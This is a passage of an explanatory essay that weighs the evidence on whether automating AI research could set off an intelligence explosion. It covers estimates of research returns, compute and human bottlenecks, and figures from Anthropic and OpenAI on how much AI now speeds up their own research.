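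That range applies to a period when computers were also getting faster. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

The figure of 4 comes from dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut that, for Stockfish, gave an answer almost three times too high. The two possible doublings and the reduction for fixed hardware are judgments. Forethought says its estimates are very uncertain, and its final range covers almost every outcome in dispute. At 0.5, software would improve by the same amount each year. At 2, each doubling would take 29% less time than the last. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is reasonable but not established.

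Newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are a little higher, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report them in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

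How soon that happens depends heavily on how fast progress is initially. By the formula above, if the doubling time starts at 12 months, a tenfold speed-up would take more than three years with an r of 1.9 and more than eight years with an r of 1.2. If it starts at one month, the same speed-up would take about three months with the higher r and about eight months with the lower.

### Felten's comparison with chess

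Chess also supplied one of the best-known objections to Good. In his second post for Princeton CITP, the one with the straight-line graph of chess ratings, Ed Felten asks what would follow if designing machines had the same diminishing returns, so that each multiplication of a machine's intelligence added only a fixed amount to its speed as a designer. If I is the machine's intelligence and k a constant, then

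speed of growth of I = k × log(I).

After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T × log(T), so it grows only slightly faster than it would at a constant rate. Suppose a machine gains one unit of intelligence a month when it has 10 units, two a month when it has 100, and three a month when it has 1,000. Getting from 10 to 100 takes about four and a half years, and getting from 100 to 1,000 takes another 28.

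Felten's mathematics is right, but he uses the wrong part of the chess record. The ratings show how much better a program plays with more computing power. Good's argument depends on how much faster research goes with more or better researchers, and the Stockfish estimate measures something closer to that. Growth in proportion to T × log(T) corresponds to an r barely above 0.5. The central estimate for Stockfish is 0.83, so Felten's formula fits the research behind a chess program less well than it fits the program's play.

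If extra intelligence takes the form of extra copies, his formula also implies that a million AI researchers would make progress only twice as fast as a thousand. Large research teams do waste effort, but it is hard to believe they waste that much.

Felten says that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, but he finds it very plausible because of his background in computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. He is right about the more modest point that machines' ability to design machines doesn't by itself imply an explosion, and that people who predict one have to show that the returns are high enough. Researchers have tried to show this by estimating r, but so far their estimates haven't settled the question.

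### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even keeping up a steady pace takes more and more effort.

Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, farming and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. For the United States economy, a well-known estimate of r is about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data. If AI research had returns that low, automating it would not cause an explosion.

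But harder ideas don't always mean slower progress, because the number of AIs doing research grows too. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two copies of it. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third 4.5, ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

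Diminishing returns are compatible with an r far above the threshold, and computer chips are a real example. Chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips, yet Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That is an r of about 7, although Forethought thinks it may be somewhat too high. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but his conclusion requires them to get harder fast enough to outweigh the growing number of AI researchers.

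Progress in AI software may have been unusually easy until now because computing power kept growing. Each increase let researchers try methods that nobody could have tested before, so they kept finding new easy ideas. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching among the same methods, and Forethought accepts that returns could then fall more steeply than they have in the past.

### Compute for experiments

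AI researchers test their ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of compute. If the number of researchers doubles while the amount of compute stays the same, each researcher can run only half as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for instance by planning experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, compute caps research output, however many researchers there are.

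Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used two models and got opposite answers.

The first model measures compute as the total available for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, so researchers could largely replace compute and an explosion remains possible.

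In the second model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate for σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

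The data are too weak to decide between the two models. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the compute for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but a gap that large makes the assumption look unreliable. The assumption is a particular problem for the second model, because it means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data.

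Forethought offers several reasons to think AI could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And AI researchers could stop an experiment as soon as they had their answer, or work on methods that need little training.

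The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But it will also build more capable models with the same hardware, and if its experiments have to grow in proportion to those models, it can run no more of them than before. The case for an explosion therefore depends on learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from these experiments, and that it isn't enough for them to be informative.

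A shortage of compute could prevent an explosion even if the historical estimates of r are right. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, and σ is exactly 1. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%. With an r of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 59% more effort than the last, so the doubling times rise from 12 months to 15 and then 19. Without the shortage, they would fall from 12 months to 9.5 and then 7.6. With the shortage, r would have to be above 3 for progress to keep accelerating.

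The two-thirds share comes from Ho and Whitfill's post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to an automatically written summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for compute in this way cuts the effective returns to about a third, below 1. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from the same work. Those estimates point to an explosion only if compute for experiments doesn't hold research back, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that mixed. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve.

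### Tasks that AI can't do

The derivation also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their part limits the overall speed. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work, measured by the time it takes now. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about five times as fast, and if AI does it a hundred times as fast, about nine times. However good the AI is, research can't become more than ten times as fast.

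Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this share as falling while the technology improves and AI gets more research out of each unit of compute. If the share halves each time the technology doubles, the maximum speed of research at least doubles too. If it shrinks more slowly, people become a growing obstacle. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it covers only one of the two bottlenecks.

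Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Without such data, the objection explains how an explosion could fail but is no reason to expect a particular limit.

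AI might also improve only some parts of a system. If a model's training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them need almost no compute but can't improve the other, training becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, computer code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the part that is holding it back. A growth spurt could easily be mistaken for the start of an explosion.

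Training also takes time. Runs for the largest models can last three months or more, and if every improvement required a new run that long, improvements could not arrive faster than that. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute. They could also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch. Training would then delay an explosion more than prevent it, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

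Even a feedback loop that overcame all these obstacles might not make AI better at everything. Finding a faster algorithm is one of the tasks that a computer can score automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. Because the broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, they could keep improving at their old pace while the narrow skills made software efficiency grow super-exponentially.

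## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these are the most direct evidence on whether AI progress has started to speed itself up. But AI can do a large part of the work much faster and still speed up the whole project by much less. For example, a team might spend half its time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI takes over the coding and does it ten times as fast, coding takes 5% of the original project time and the other work still takes 50%. The team finishes in 55% of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

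Here AI writes all the code and makes one task ten times as fast, but the research programme speeds up by only 80%. If checking the AI's code took as long as writing it by hand used to, AI could write every line without saving any time.

Research that has sped up won't necessarily keep getting faster. If the team's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, they will now gain 18, and if nothing else changes, they will still gain 18 a year a decade later.

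### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% covers only production lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may understate Claude's part, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than from people.

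Other figures vary just as much in what they measure. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, while a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30%. Some claims have also come too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, that probably wasn't true even at Anthropic seven months later.

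In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

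A modest improvement in Claude could have produced that jump if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, so it doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as useful in six months. The ratings are also rough. Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

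The index also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads had taken up 26% of staff time and now took none, research would be about 35% faster, plus any speedup from Claude's help with other tasks.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs a lot of supervision, and someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

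OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that fails after eight hours counts as much as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

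Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell the agents they describe. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data similar to what its employees have, which could allow a proper check.

### Speed-ups on single tasks

Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

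The 52 compares the speed of the finished code with that of the starting code, not Claude's working speed with a person's. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Both models started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that Claude improved at this kind of work.

In a second test, closer to real research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working a 40-hour week, and used $18,000 of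 compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

If people still have to choose what to try, their judgment limits how much this automation can achieve. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the researcher or the model chose better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

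Anthropic had picked moments when researchers did badly, so a score above 50% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If a normal day contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, researchers would make the better choice 58% of the time. The improvement between the two models is more informative than either score.

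### From eight times the code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

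People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment with AI tools from early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use them on each task. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are much better, so we can infer little about current productivity from the result, but it is a good reason to distrust the poll. METR made a similar criticism of productivity surveys when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

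Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and the lead author of its original time-horizon paper, tried to work out what writing eight times as much code implies for research. The 1.8-fold speed-up in the opening example assumed that every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Code output could then never more than double, because the other work would limit it. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must be writing more code for each result than before.

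Kwa therefore assumed that extra code can partly make up for other work. For people who spent half their time coding before AI, his simplest model is

research output = √(code output × other output).

Eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This result hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code replaces other work.

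| σ between code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other research work, people will spend less time writing it. AI must then have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much, and they gain a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, people will write it nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out, so the overall speed-up of research is similar in both cases.

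The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's experiment, programmers who were allowed AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which implies that each researcher is about twice as productive. Some of the extra code is also barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other.

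Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make each researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no one else did.

The research programme speeds up by less than that because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, research becomes about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require labour to become 3.5 times as productive.

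This is consistent with Anthropic's own assessment in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's progress. But Anthropic hasn't published its method, so its estimate could be far below 1.7.

By the same rule, tripling compute makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, so one year of hardware growth speeds up research about as much as coding agents had in total by mid-2026. Any rise in the companies' pace could easily come from hardware. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

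Anthropic has also found that removing one bottleneck exposes another. Its staff now produce code faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, which still leaves people with plenty to check.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

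Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain itself. They found that each point on the Epoch index has made research about 9% more productive, and that the feedback would sustain itself only at 15% per point.

The threshold calculation starts from an estimate that past models gained one point for roughly every 15% increase in training compute. If better software has the same effect as more hardware, a one-point gain requires about 15% more efficient software.

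Next they estimated how quickly improvements get harder to find. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r, the returns to research, is about 1. At that value, software that is 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by 15% to maintain the pace, and by more to increase it.

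Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit when the earlier model came out and made them four times as productive by the time of the later one, as Anthropic's poll suggests. On those assumptions, each point raises productivity by 9%. If each point raised it by 15%, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive.

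The fourfold gain is probably too high. It also covers only people's work, whereas the condition applies to all research effort, including compute. Kwa's estimates over the same 16 points are lower.

| Gain since February 2025 | Gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 4 times (staff poll) | 9% |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate per researcher) | 6% |
| 1.7 times (the same, allowing for compute) | 3% |

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues got their r by dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that gave an answer almost three times too high for Stockfish. If r is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 31%. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2 and the threshold about 7%. The poll's figure would then exceed the threshold, but neither of Kwa's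 would.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the gain per point would be 3% in the first half and 15% in the second. The average would still be 9%, even though the feedback had just reached the threshold. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic, where code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

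The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, according to a company post from July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. The increase is hard to interpret, because a hundredfold rise from almost nothing can still leave a small share, and they found no public data on what AI companies spend on running agents for research.

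Their calculation may be too optimistic because it treats better software and more hardware as interchangeable. They cite evidence that better training methods cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of 2.5 a year, but by a factor of only 1.5 for small ones. If new methods mainly help larger models, AI researchers could invent them faster than companies can build the computers needed to use them.

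However, the calculation leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already within individual companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Investors still provide most of the money AI companies spend, so this loop depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn later.

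### Whether AI's abilities are already rising faster because of AI

Alongside its evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic reports that time horizons have gone from doubling every seven months to every four. The timing makes a causal link doubtful. Time horizons and the Epoch index both began rising faster in 2024, when output per engineer at Anthropic was still flat and Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code, so AI's help with coding there can't have caused the speed-up.

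Between September 2024 and September 2026, while AI took over most of Anthropic's coding, the best score on the Epoch index kept rising at about 14 points a year. If research had become 1.7 times as fast and nothing else had changed, the pace would have risen to about 24 points a year.

This is evidence against a large effect so far, but not strong evidence. Improvements may have become harder to find at the same time, in which case AI's help kept the pace from falling. The effect may also be too recent to show up. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below total human working time until June 2026, and the models they help develop will come out later.

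In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos followed two months later with a dramatic improvement in hacking. He thinks this could be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but says it is too early to tell. Shorter gaps between releases don't prove that progress is accelerating, because a company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

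Some people running this research think the feedback has begun. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

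Amodei's statement doesn't necessarily contradict his company's statement in June that "we are not there yet". Anthropic was using "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that other people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. AI already does that, and so do most technologies. For example, people use computers to design computers. Neither definition requires progress to accelerate.

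In the September paper that Pachocki co-wrote, Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold speed-up that would come only after AI has taken over all AI research, so their result is compatible with weak feedback today. But research could also accelerate substantially before full automation, a possibility that METR's review criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking.

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a small METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting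 competitions.
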